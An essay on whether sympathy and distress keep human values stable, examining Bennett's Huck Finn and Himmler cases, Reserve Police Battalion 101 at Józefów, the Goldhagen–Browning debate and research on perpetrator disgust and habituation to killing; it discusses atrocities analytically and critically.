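# Ideology, addiction and conversion: how strongly feeling and reward hold human values in place

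## How a feeling could hold a value in place, and three ways the conflict can end

People change their minds about religion, politics and matters of fact, but mostly go on caring about the same things. One familiar explanation is that feeling and reward hold their values in place. Someone may accept a new doctrine, but a stranger's scream still distresses them, pain still repels them and they still miss their friends. On this view, these reactions limit how much the doctrine can change what they value.

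Some people seem to have gone much further than the explanation allows. They include perpetrators of atrocities, ordinary people who hurt someone because an authority told them to, members of high-demand groups (groups that claim most of a member's time, loyalty and outside ties), martyrs, addicts and converts. Some participants in a debate about artificial intelligence also use the explanation as a premise. They argue that empathy and pain keep human values steady, so an AI system without such feelings would lack what keeps goals from shifting.

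A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting and would stand by on reflection. A person can act against a value without losing it, as when a man who values kindness snaps at his children. Value drift is a lasting change in a person's values that the earlier self would not have endorsed. An affective anchor is a feeling or reward response, such as empathy, aversion to pain or attachment to others, that supposedly keeps a value from changing. In an override, the person has the feeling but acts against it, and the value may or may not have changed. A soldier who shoots a prisoner may be ashamed of it for the rest of his life, or he may come to think that prisoners deserve shooting. His values have drifted only in the second case, but a record of what he did that day would be the same in both.

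### What it takes for a feeling to hold a value

Take a father who has always gone to his daughter when she cries at night. He reads that babies should learn to fall asleep alone, and he decides to stay out of her room. For his feeling to hold the old value against the new rule, four things have to happen:

1. The feeling arises. He hears the crying and it distresses him.
2. He reads the feeling as a reason against the act. He takes his distress as a sign that leaving her is wrong, where he might have put it down to softness.
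3. The feeling outweighs rival motives, such as his wish to sleep, his faith in the book and his reluctance to quarrel with his wife.
4. The feeling corrects the principle that demanded the act. Next morning he drops the rule or amends it.

If he goes in to the baby at two in the morning and despises himself for it, he still accepts the rule the next night. If he wears earplugs, the four steps never start. The book may be right about babies. The four steps describe only how a feeling could constrain someone, not whether it should.

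A feeling could also constrain people more or less strongly. It could be a veto, so that a person who feels for the victim will not do the thing. It could be a deterrent, which makes the act harder but which enough fear, reward or social pressure can outweigh. Or it could bring people back later, once the pressure has gone, to what they cared about before. A feeling might be weak as a veto but still bring people back in this way. For example, someone might kill without much hesitation during a war and find afterwards that he cannot live with it.

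### Bennett's three consciences

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, used a boy from a novel and two real men to study what happens when sympathy conflicts with a bad morality. He called a morality bad if he deeply disapproved of its principles and expected his readers to disapprove too. Someone who holds a bad morality still accepts it sincerely, and may find it as hard to live up to as anyone finds a decent one. He used "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, including pity, horror at someone's pain and reluctance to bring misfortune on them. He insisted that such a feeling is not a judgement about what one ought to do. For example, when a sick child clings to its mother and screams as the doctor approaches, her sympathy pulls her to hold the child close, but she would probably be wrong to give in to it.

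In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience starts to torment him. Everything he has learned in rural Missouri implies that he is helping to rob a woman who never harmed him. He resolves to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe, while Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two slave-hunters then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot get the words out, and says the man is white.

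Bennett noticed that the reasons in this episode are all on one side. Huck has arguments for giving Jim up: Jim is Miss Watson's property, Huck is complicit in his escape, and strangers own Jim's children. Against these he has only a sick feeling and a loss of resolve. He concludes that he was too weak to do right, and that since doing right is so much trouble, he will give it up and do whatever "come handiest at the time". It never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong. His feeling decides what he does, although he never treats it as a reason, and his principle does not change. If Jim's freedom had depended on a second encounter, Huck's feeling would have had to override that principle again.

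Heinrich Himmler, the head of the S.S., is Bennett's example of the opposite outcome because, in Bennett's reading, he felt sympathy and overrode it. On 4 October 1943 Himmler spoke to S.S. generals at Posen, in occupied Poland, and talked openly about the extermination of the Jews. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand, and he praised them for having stuck it out while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett took this to mean that Himmler despised the easy course of killing off one's sympathies, and admired men who kept them and acted against them. Bennett also cited Felix Kersten, who treated Himmler for years. Kersten reported that Himmler called the killing a great burden, and attributed Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions to a divided mind.

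The evidence for that reading is poor. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton points to an earlier passage of the same speech, where Himmler said that an S.S. man must be decent and loyal to members of "our own blood" and to nobody else. He called the others "human animals" and said it was a crime against German blood to worry about them. The passage is about Russians, Czechs and other non-Germanic peoples, and Himmler came to the Jews only later, but nothing suggests that he thought the S.S. owed Jews any more decency. The stomach pains are also poor evidence. According to Peter Longerich's biography, which Holton cites, Himmler was already discussing them with his fiancée in 1928, years before the killings, and blamed them on the strain of constant self-discipline.

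The historian Jason Dawsey similarly concludes in the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* (2023) that Himmler expressed sympathy for the men who had to do the killing but none for the people they killed. Two days after the first speech, Himmler told Nazi Party district leaders that the "Jewish question" had been the hardest of his life, and he defended killing children on the grounds that they might otherwise grow up to take revenge. *Moral Delusion* (1981), an early reply to Bennett, raises a different doubt. Its notes point to passages in Kersten's memoirs where Himmler answers pleas for the Jews by saying that Hitler would have him hanged. He may therefore have been acting from fear or servility, which would make him a weak example of principle overriding pity.

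The speech is better evidence about the men in the room. *Partial Translation of Document 1919-PS* (1946), which American prosecutors published in English in Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression, shows how much effort Himmler put into addressing feelings he expected other people to have. He recalled the purge of June 1934, when S.S. men shot their own comrades. He said it had appalled everyone, and that each man was certain he would do it again if ordered. He complained that all Germans approved of exterminating the Jews, but that each then wanted to exempt one "decent Jew". He told the generals that they had done their duty out of love for their people.

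In the German Historical Institute's edited text, *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*, Himmler (1943) also answers an imagined objector, who refuses to have women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because the work would kill them and is therefore inhuman. He replies that this man is murdering his own blood, since German soldiers will die without the ditch. Himmler redirects the man's feeling towards the sons of German mothers and turns his reluctance into a kind of guilt towards them. The man continues to have the feeling but loses his grounds for treating it as a reason to refuse. A general who still could not answer for an order was to say so. His superior would usually insist, but might instead conclude that the man's nerve had gone and let him retire on a pension.

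Himmler's speech should be read with care, because he was flattering his audience and a man can shudder at a heap of corpses without pitying the dead. The killers' own nausea and trembling are separate evidence. The speech does show that a man who organised mass murder saw his subordinates' fellow-feeling as an obstacle and thought he could get round it with a counter-argument and a competing loyalty.

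Bennett's remaining case is Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century New England theologian. Edwards preached that God justly condemns people to endless torment, arguing that an offence against an infinitely excellent being deserves infinite punishment. He taught that the saved in heaven would watch the damned suffer and feel no pity, because they would know that God felt none and that pity was therefore unfitting. Bennett looked for signs that this pained Edwards and found none, and he suspected that ordinary sympathy played little part in Edwards's life.

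That is a guess from sermons, and Bennett half admits that he may be doing Edwards an injustice. A preacher who pitied his congregation might also describe hell as vividly as he could, to keep them out of it. But the argument about the saints raises a problem whatever Edwards privately felt. If he never had much sympathy, he had no strong feeling to hold his values in place, and we can learn little from his case about people who do. If his sympathy had adjusted to his doctrine, that is much worse for the claim that feeling can hold a value in place, because a feeling that changes to fit a belief cannot protect a value from that belief.

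### What Bennett concluded, and the case of Wilfred Owen

None of the three revised a principle because of what he felt. Bennett thought that people can do this and sometimes should. His example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became, in Bennett's words, "a virtual pacifist". Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est" describes a man who is too slow with his gas mask and chokes to death in front of his comrades. It ends by rejecting as an old lie Horace's line that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. In Bennett's account, a person can become unable to hold a principle when it conflicts too badly with the pity or revulsion they feel on seeing what it leads to.

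All four steps occur in Owen's case. But Bennett says he cannot document Owen's change of conscience in detail, and the poem is a finished work of art, not a diary of how he lost a belief. Owen had also learned in France what gas does to a man's lungs, and it is hard to say how much of the change came from the feeling and how much from the facts that produced that feeling.

The young Owen might well have rejected the man he became. If so, his change counts as value drift driven by feeling. The same pity that might keep one person from adopting a cruel principle can lead another to abandon one he already holds. Whether feeling stabilises a person's values depends on which values he starts with and what he then sees.

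Bennett concludes that a person should keep his sympathies sharp and his principles open to them, since his morality could surely be improved and he cannot see from the inside where it is wrong. But he does not give sympathy a "blank cheque". He believed that it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things in that war would have been right not to let them make him a pacifist. Principles can also keep people acting well when they are angry, depressed or mean, which feelings cannot do. A decent person's values can therefore require him to override sympathy, as the mother does when she hands her child to the doctor.

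### Whether Huck's feeling was blind

Most of the replies concern Bennett's sharp separation of feeling from judgement. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), accepts that Huck acts against his own best judgement but denies that a brute feeling moves him. During weeks on the raft, she argues, he keeps noticing that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He even finds himself apologising to Jim at one point, which his society would have thought absurd. He never reflects on any of this, but through it he comes to perceive Jim as a person like himself, and that perception makes him unable to turn Jim in. If he had acted from a reflex, like the human fondness for big-eyed animals, he would deserve no credit. Arpaly thinks he instead responds to the reason that makes his act right, without knowing that it makes the act right.

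Her comparison case is an invented extremist called Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron wants to kill a Jewish woman but refrains because of this principle. He does the right thing conscientiously, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes it right. His principle, though nasty, restrains him when his feelings would not have.

Much of the later argument is about praise. Sliwa (2016) holds that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right, which Huck, on Arpaly's reading, does not. Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, answers another critic of this kind by arguing that many everyday moral responses to people do not depend on any moral belief about them. He also reverses Arpaly's order, so that Huck responds to Jim first and his sense of Jim's humanity comes out of that response. For the question of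 what holds values in place, whether Huck deserves praise matters less than whether his feeling carries information. If it does, it can influence his beliefs, and the correction of his principle is less mysterious than Bennett suggests. The feeling is then also easier to attack, because anything that changes how Huck sees Jim will change what he feels.

Holton goes further and doubts that Huck was ever convinced he was doing wrong. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour in 1895, he introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience", and he added a line in which Huck cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Twain made these additions for the stage about ten years after the novel, so they are better evidence of how he had come to see the scene than of what the novel implies. Holton's general proposal does not depend on them. He compares sympathy to eyesight.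 Seeing something normally makes a person believe it immediately and involuntarily, and he suggests that feeling for someone pushes us toward moral beliefs in the same way. A person can resist this pressure, just as people who have measured two lines and found them equal can reject the impression that they are unequal. But the lines still look unequal, and the conflict remains.

If Holton is right, people who act against their sympathy should feel a lasting strain that might later pull them back. But he points out that a person can relieve the strain either by changing what he does or by changing what he thinks of it. In the second case, the discomfort can strengthen the principle it ought to correct. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister, whom Holton cites, collected many cases of people who took part in atrocities and came to judge that they were right to do so.

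Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, argues against both Bennett and Arpaly using the rest of the novel. In its closing chapters, Jim is a prisoner on a plantation, and Huck could free him easily. Instead, he goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan for a romantic escape. For three weeks the boys fill Jim's cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and they hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which wrecks his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well that worked. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathy was unreliable and that he probably never saw Jim as an equal.

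Those chapters are doubtful evidence. Clarke follows the critics who read them as an allegory of how white Americans treated freed slaves after the Civil War. If they are right, Twain may have made Huck cruel there to fit the allegory. Clarke's evidence from the raft episode is harder to dismiss. When Jim talks of rescuing his children, Huck sympathizes with their owner, a man he has never met, and feels nothing for the children or their mother. Slavery has already shaped whom Huck sympathizes with, so his sympathy is a poor independent check on slavery.

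Near the end, Huck reconciles his loyalty to Jim with his other beliefs by deciding that Jim is "white inside". Clarke treats this as an exception that lets Huck keep the rule. The Germans Himmler complained about did much the same. They each made an exception for one Jew they considered decent, but did not object to the programme. In both cases the feeling for someone the person knows is real, and it may save that one life. But the principle survives because the person has classed his friend as a special case.

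Twain had seen something like it as a boy. In a recollection that Holton quotes, he was ten when a man in his town threw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man for being clumsy and killed him. Twain knew that the owner had a right to do it, yet it seemed to him "a pitiful thing and somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why. Nobody in the village approved, and nobody said much. Twain wrote this about half a century later, long after he had come to hate slavery, and he may have remembered his younger self as more troubled than he was. Even so, he describes a whole community where people felt the killing was wrong but left slavery in place.

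### Cases selected by their outcome

Huck's lie to the slave-hunters is not evidence of how often sympathy wins, because Twain chose the outcome. Real cases are also selected by outcome, though less obviously. People study Himmler and Oskar Schindler, the Nazi Party member who protected his Jewish workers, because of what they did. No one writes a biography of a clerk who felt a moment's pity and arranged a transfer to another office. Nearly all the evidence against affective anchors therefore comes from people we study because the anchor failed in them.

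Suppose a researcher finds a hundred men who shot civilians under orders, and all of them convincingly report having felt pity. If 110 men received the order, pity stopped at most ten of them. If 10,000 did, 99 percent did not shoot, and pity may have been a large part of the reason. The hundred testimonies would be the same in both cases. The researcher also needs a count of the men who faced the same pressure and did not shoot, and some idea of why, since a man may also refuse out of fear or dislike of his commander. Such counts are hard to get because some people leave before the order comes, and a general who took the pension Himmler described might appear in the files as an ordinary retirement.

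Even without a count of such cases, one well-documented person who felt for his victim and killed him anyway is enough to show that the feeling does not always prevent killing. To estimate how much pressure it takes to override the feeling, researchers need to know what proportion of people gave way, preferably under more than one degree of pressure. To find out whether the feeling pulls people back, they need to trace people after the war has ended, or after they have left the group or stopped taking the drug, including those who never wrote a memoir.

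## Distress during killing, and how it was explained away or dulled

Records from one German police unit in occupied Poland allow a rough count of the men who were ordered to kill and did not. On 13 July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot about 1,500 Jews from the village of Józefów, after its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. West German investigators later questioned 210 former members of the battalion. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, used those interrogations to work out who took up the offer, who began shooting and stopped, and who carried on all day.

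### The offer at Józefów

The battalion had about 500 men. Most of the rank and file were dockers, drivers, warehousemen and salesmen from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before Hitler took power, so they knew moral standards other than his.

Major Wilhelm Trapp, whom the men called "Papa Trapp", told his officers about the order the day before. One of them, a reserve lieutenant who owned a timber business, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and he was assigned to escort to Lublin the Jewish men selected for labour. The other men heard at dawn, standing in a half-circle around Trapp, who was fighting back tears. He told them he disliked the order but it came from above, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children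 in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then came forward and handed in their rifles.

That is about one man in forty, but it is a poor measure of how many were distressed. The men had only just learned what they were there to do. In his later book, quoted in LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, Browning stresses how little time they had to think. Some of the younger men may also have assumed that the offer did not apply to them. Many of those who shot said afterwards that they had not heard the offer or could not remember it.

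More men tried to get out of the shooting as it came closer. The battalion doctor drew a human figure on the ground and showed the first company where to aim. Several men then asked their captain for other work, but he refused. Others asked the first sergeant, who put them on guard duty. In the second company, one man told his lieutenant that he was "very weak", and the lieutenant released him. A few hung around the trucks and tried to look busy.

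In the first company, each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to kill, made that person lie face down, and fired into the neck at point-blank range. Some men started and then could not go on. One stopped after shooting an old woman. Another reached the fourth round, fired past his victim, ran into the trees and vomited. A third apparently managed the first killing, but asked to stop when he discovered that his second victim was a fellow German, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter.

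No one recorded how many dropped out in this way. Browning (2024), *Ordinary Men*, an excerpt from his 1992 book, estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. He believes that almost all of the others were horrified and disgusted, at least at first, but killed anyway. If he is roughly right, several times as many men avoided killing as stepped forward when Trapp made his offer. Distress stopped some of these men from killing, but for most of the battalion it was at best a deterrent that fairly modest pressure outweighed.

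The pressure was modest because refusing was not very dangerous. Browning writes that in hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a single case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The men who stayed out of the killing at Józefów faced extra guard duty, missed promotions and contempt. One said that his officers wanted only "men" with them and considered him "no man". But the lieutenant with the timber business went home to Hamburg that November and won a promotion. Fear of looking weak in front of comrades seems to have mattered more than fear of the authorities.

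Even the men who refused to shoot seldom treated their revulsion as a reason against the massacre. Most said they were too weak, because any other reason would have sounded like an accusation against the men who were shooting. Like Huck Finn, they described the feeling that stopped them as a failing. Some may have privately thought the killing was wrong and claimed weakness out of tact. But claiming weakness only kept individual men out of the firing squads. It didn't challenge the order, and other men shot the people they would have shot. One policeman admitted that he only began to consider years later that what he had done was not right.

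### Goldhagen's reading

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen thought Browning had misunderstood these men. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* he argued that most of the killers believed the killing was just and necessary. He attributed this to what he called "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were so dangerous that Germany had to get rid of them, by expulsion or murder. He argued that this belief was already normal in Germany before the Nazis and that the killers shared it with most of their compatriots. The two men debated at a symposium in Washington, and their speeches appear in Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier (1996), *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*.

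Goldhagen relied on behaviour that is hard to explain if the killers were reluctant. One member of Battalion 101 testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads, including at Józefów, that some had to stay behind. Battalion members ordered copies of photographs of its operations as souvenirs. During a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing Jews. The guards then killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

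Goldhagen drew the opposite conclusion from Trapp's offer. He argued that shooting a child from a few feet away is so gruesome that anyone who disapproved would have wanted to get out of it. Since few men accepted the offer, he concluded that most must have approved. He assumed that disapproval and horror together are normally enough to make someone accept an easy way out, which is the point in dispute. If embarrassment in front of comrades can outweigh both, we can infer little about a man's beliefs from his failure to step forward.

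Browning's best reply to Goldhagen was the testimony of Oswald Rufeisen, who had no reason to make the killers look better. Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. The second in command there was an enthusiastic killer, but three of the thirteen Germans consistently stayed away from operations against Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them about it. Rufeisen had the impression that the Germans considered this killing "dirty" and preferred not to discuss it, although they regarded fighting partisans as proper military work. The three men made up 23 percent of the post, which is close to Browning's estimate for Battalion 101. Goldhagen had said that this estimate had no basis in evidence. One small police post cannot confirm the estimate, but it makes it more plausible.

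Browning also pointed to fourteen young Luxembourgers in the battalion, who had not grown up in Germany. A German witness said that they took part in every action of their company. If so, men without the peculiarly German beliefs Goldhagen described could do the same things. But the claim comes from a single witness, and the two Luxembourgers who published memoirs did not mention Jews at all.

In *Perpetrator Motivation*, the philosopher Nick Zangwill gives little weight to the photographs, because people pose with the expression they think the occasion demands. He gives more weight to what surviving victims said about cruelty and enjoyment, because the killers did not care what their victims thought of them and so had no reason to pretend. He thinks eliminationist antisemitism was necessary for the men to kill, but not sufficient without the other motives that Browning's work suggests.

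The disagreement is partly about how far to trust what the men told prosecutors. Goldhagen rejected much of the self-serving testimony, including claims of reluctance. Browning accepted more of it, but acknowledged that the men said almost nothing about antisemitism. They had good reason not to mention it, because West German law counted racial hatred among the base motives that made a killing murder. Claims of revulsion therefore need other evidence. There is a little for Józefów, where men described seeing others break down and officers excused some men who were shooting to miss.

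If Goldhagen is right, the men's nausea was squeamishness about a job they approved of, and we should no more expect it to stop them than expect a medical student's nausea to turn him against surgery. If Browning is right, many of the men overrode a feeling that agreed with standards they had grown up with. Browning also describes policemen who were horrified in the woods outside Józefów and later volunteered casually for firing squads, so evidence of zeal from later operations does not show what the same men felt on the first morning.

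### Weakness, or the burden of duty

A man who feels sick while killing someone could conclude that he should not be killing. At Józefów, the obvious alternative was to conclude that he was weak, which would give him a reason to toughen himself. Captain Hoffmann, who had berated the first man to step out, suffered from stomach cramps that Browning attributes at least partly to the killing. Hoffmann could have used his illness to get away, but he seems to have seen it as a threat to his career. He hid it from his superiors because he wanted to keep his command, and was bitter when they eventually relieved him.

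The political philosopher Hannah Arendt described a more flattering interpretation in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her 1963 book on the trial of one of the main organisers of the deportations. She thought the Nazi leadership had less trouble with the killers' consciences than with their "animal pity", a normal person's reaction to physical suffering. In her account, Himmler's solution was to redirect this pity towards the killers themselves. A killer could then think about the horrible things he had to watch, and how heavily his duty weighed on him, instead of the horrible things he was doing to people.

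Unlike someone who hardens himself because he thinks distress is weakness, someone who sees his distress as a sacrifice required by duty doesn't need to feel less of it. The worse he feels, the more he believes he has sacrificed, and he may even take his distress as evidence that he is still a decent man. Of the four steps by which a feeling could hold a value in place, the first still happens, because he feels the distress in full, but the second doesn't, because he no longer sees it as a reason to stop.

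Arendt was interpreting speeches such as the one at Posen, and she had no survey of how many killers accepted this way of thinking. Some evidence suggests that it could help. After watching a mass shooting near Minsk, Himmler told the men that their hard task was a sacred necessity. According to the historian Peter Padfield, cited in Munch-Jurisic's *Perpetrator Disgust* (2022), participants said that the speech strengthened their resolve.

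The Minsk shooting is much better known for the story that Himmler vomited at it. Many scholars repeat this as fact, but Munch-Jurisic traces it to Karl Wolff, one of Himmler's senior subordinates, who gave two different accounts. In the one he published at the time of the Eichmann trial, brain matter splashed Himmler, who wiped his face with quivering hands and vomited. Wolff later told a journalist working on a television documentary that Himmler had turned green and almost fainted, but had not vomited. In the first account Himmler also forced Wolff to watch, while in the second Wolff tried to talk Himmler out of watching.

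Padfield suspects that Wolff invented the vomiting. Wolff claimed that he and Himmler had been there by chance, but Padfield shows that Himmler had planned to inspect the shootings. Witnesses at Wolff's own trial said that Himmler stayed to see another round of killing. Wolff may have wanted to make his former chief look more human.

Sources also disagree on the date. Munch-Jurisic gives 1942, but Himmler's appointment diary, the better authority, records an execution near Minsk on 15 August 1941. The year matters because some writers think the gas chambers came about because his sickness that day led him to demand a "more humane" method. The Germans were already killing Jews in gas vans at Chełmno in December 1941, so a shock in 1942 would have come too late to start this. His sickness would not be the origin of the method even if it happened in 1941, because German doctors had been gassing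 disabled patients since 1940.

### What perpetrator disgust means

The philosopher Munch-Jurisic uses the term "perpetrator disgust" for the nausea, trembling, crying, fainting or distress that some killers experience during an atrocity or when remembering it years later. She chose the word "disgust" partly for convenience and does not insist that every case is disgust in the strict sense. Two of her cases show how hard these reactions are to interpret.

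Dražen Erdemović was a low-ranking soldier in the Bosnian Serb army when it murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. He felt ill as the victims lined up. That afternoon, after hours of shooting, he ran into the bushes and vomited a liquid that smelled of alcohol. The drinking, the killing or both may have made him vomit. Erdemović told the international tribunal in The Hague that he had at first refused to shoot, and that his commander had told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. He also testified that he refused to join a second massacre later the same day. If this is true, he shot people in the morning despite his distress because he feared death, but acted on that distress a few hours later, when other soldiers also refused to kill.

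Anwar Congo took part in the killing of alleged communists in Indonesia in the 1960s. In Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing*, he stands on a rooftop where he used to strangle people and explains that he used wire because it was less bloody. He begins to retch, recovers and goes on talking, then has to sit down and spit, though he never vomits. Many viewers have seen this as remorse, and it may have been, but he was also performing for a film crew. His choice of wire suggests that what bothered him at the time of the killings was the mess.

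Munch-Jurisic sorts the interpretations of such cases into a moral view, a non-moral view and a destructive view. On the moral view, the distress is a bodily response to the wrongness of the act, even if the person will not admit that the act is wrong. Some defenders of this view think humans are born with an aversion to killing, while others think they acquire it through their upbringing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover saw Himmler's supposed sickness at Minsk as a breakthrough of human responses. Wolff's account is unreliable, which makes this a bad example but does not refute the moral view.

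The non-moral view, that the killer is reacting to blood, noise and smell as he might in a slaughterhouse, explains some cases but not all. It fits Congo's wire and some of what happened at Józefów, where policemen who fired into the head at close range ended up covered in blood and bone. It does not fit a story that Primo Levi, the Auschwitz survivor, told about Muhsfeld, an S.S. man who ran a crematorium at Birkenau. When Muhsfeld's prisoners found a sixteen-year-old girl alive in a gas chamber, he hesitated for once, then ordered her death and left before anyone carried it out. The girl was alive, so gore does not explain his hesitation, and Browning follows Levi in calling it an instant of pity.

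Munch-Jurisic's destructive view concerns the effects of disgust, whatever the disgust means. In a 2018 chapter, also called *Perpetrator Disgust*, she argued that disgust can be a sign of aversion to violence and can also make the violence worse. A killer in distress badly wants the distress to end. He could end it by no longer killing, but if everyone around him treats the killing as necessary and his distress as weakness, he will look for another way. He may drink, work faster to get the killing over with, or turn his disgust against the victims and tell himself that they are disgusting. In her book, she writes that the most common result is more violence.

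That claim goes further than the cases allow. The policeman who vomited in the forest at Józefów stayed there for hours and then rode back to the village, and others who could not bear the killing were also excused. Distress got these men out of the killing, and without a count of cases nobody can say which result is most common. Munch-Jurisic does establish that people can feel violent revulsion and still go on killing, and that the revulsion can help to drive the killing.

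Munch-Jurisic calls her own position a contextual view. In a short essay on the book, she argues that a gut feeling only signals that something has violated a value the person has absorbed. That value may not be a good one, or even one the person still accepts. For example, someone who grew up in a racist household may feel uneasy sharing a meal with a person they sincerely regard as an equal. People can come to feel the same kind of disgust at murder or at a neighbour's religion, depending on what their society teaches.

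A feeling is a poor check on the society that trained it, as with Huck's sympathy for the slave-owner. But the contextual view also explains how distress sometimes leads someone to change a principle. The book discusses an officer who had a strong physical reaction to one execution on death row, spent a long time thinking about it, and turned against the death penalty. He was able to take that time because he was not under pressure to keep shooting. The distress made him reconsider what he was doing, but he needed the reflection to reach a conclusion.

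*Perpetrator disgust as the embodiment of guilt in morally complex cases* (2024), a commentary on her book, argues that she gives too little weight to the feeling itself. It proposes extending the contextual view so that the moral feeling that comes with disgust can have some meaning of its own, especially in people who are not typical perpetrators. This is plausible for someone like the officer, who may have felt guilty before he could say why. His guilt would then have been more than a signal that some value was at stake. In her reply, *Motivation and moral psychology in perpetrator disgust*, she notes that several other commentators pressed her on how emotions motivate people. Her critics could be right that the feeling has moral meaning, but it could still be too weak to reliably restrain a man in a firing squad.

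### How the feeling fades

Reinterpretation leaves the distress in place, but over weeks or months many killers also felt less of it. Browning found that the men who shot all day at Józefów had a much easier time in later operations, when they cleared ghettos, packed people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp and hunted down those who had escaped to the forests. Nothing they did afterwards seemed so terrible to them. Most of the men who had avoided shooting at Józefów and did nothing to repair their reputation for weakness were able to stay out of later killings too. The first day probably both hardened the shooters and separated men who were already different from one another.

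Alcohol helped dull the men's distress from the start. Men in the firing squads had bottles during the day, and the officers provided extra alcohol that night, when the men ate almost nothing. One policeman who did not drink said that most of his comrades drank so much only because of the many shootings, and that such a life was intolerable when sober. His remark suggests that the killing still distressed them, though drinking made it easier to do again the next day.

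Division of labour spared the men of Battalion 101 the sight that distressed them. In the larger operations after Józefów, German officers often used other units for the shooting, or sent the victims to Treblinka, where others killed them out of sight. The men of the battalion formed the cordon or drove people to the trains. Thirty years later they still could not hide their horror at the point-blank shootings, but they spoke of the deportations with detachment. Their standard phrase was "I was only in the police cordon there". The deportations killed many more people than the shooting at Józefów had, but they distressed the men less because the men were further from the deaths.

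The move from shooting to gas also spared the killers some of this distress. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote in a Polish prison that the use of gas had been a relief, because he had dreaded having to shoot women and children. Concern for the killers' nerves was not the only reason for the change, since gas was faster and needed fewer Germans. But Höss saw the problem as the experience of shooting, so a new method solved it without his having to change his mind about the victims or about whether he should kill them.

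In Greece, the military police under the junta of 1967 to 1974 trained recruits in a way that dulled such reactions. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros interviewed sixteen former soldiers who had served as torturers and found nothing in their earlier lives to suggest unusual cruelty. Their training began with beatings and humiliation of the recruits themselves. It then introduced them to violence against prisoners in steps, each slightly worse than the last. A recruit first carried food to the cells and was occasionally ordered to hit someone. Later he stood guard while others tortured prisoners, then joined in group beatings, and finally took charge of a prisoner himself.

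This resembles how therapists treat a phobia of spiders, by bringing the patient gradually closer to one until it no longer frightens them. But the Greek recruits also learned to obey instantly, feared punishment and had privileges that other soldiers did not, so interviews cannot show how much gradual exposure contributed. Haritos-Fatouros also interviewed men who had completed the training, and interviews with recruits who could not bear it would have shown more about how often it failed.

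Writers on military training often cite an unreliable figure from *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. Later authors took this as proof of a natural resistance to killing, which armies then learned to train away. Marshall said the figure came from interviews with infantry companies after battle, but in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported finding no sign of such a calculation in Marshall's surviving notebooks. An officer who had accompanied Marshall on many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Soldiers also hold their fire because they cannot see a target or do not want to give away their position, so Marshall's percentage does not measure reluctance to kill, though most people may well feel it.

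In a laboratory, researchers can control how much killing someone has already done. In 2007 the psychologist Andy Martens and colleagues asked students to drop pill bugs, a kind of woodlouse, into what looked like a grinding machine. The bugs were unharmed, but the students did not know this. Those who had to put more bugs through the machine in a practice round went on to put more through when they could set their own pace. The effect appeared among students who saw at least some similarity between themselves and the bugs, which suggests that they were not merely getting used to the task. People who felt they had done something slightly wrong may have carried on partly to convince themselves that it was all right.

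The woodlice experiment shows, on a very small scale, how discomfort about an act can lead to more of it, as Munch-Jurisic suspects. But a student grinding up woodlice for a psychologist is in a very different situation from a policeman killing people in a Polish forest. If she is right about killers, a person who is mildly troubled by what he has done and has no acceptable way to stop may be more likely to repeat it than someone who is not troubled at all.

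Some people come to enjoy violence. Lieutenant Gnade of Battalion 101 once rushed his men back from Minsk so they would not have to take part in a killing. According to Browning, he later learned to enjoy killing and became the battalion's most sadistic officer. The psychologists Thomas Elbert and Roland Weierstall, with their colleagues, have studied how people come to commit violence for enjoyment, which they call "appetitive aggression". They interviewed former fighters in several countries, including Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and developed a questionnaire with questions such as whether it was exciting to make an opponent suffer. Many fighters reported enjoying violence. Some said their first killing was horrible, but later ones became easier and eventually thrilling, almost like hunting.

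The fighters were recalling past events, and some may have exaggerated their enjoyment because their group admired ferocity. We also can't tell from the interviews how many of them enjoyed violence before they joined. But if a man's account of the change is accurate, enjoyment replaced his distress. At first the distress gave him at least some reason to avoid the next killing, and by the end he was looking forward to it.

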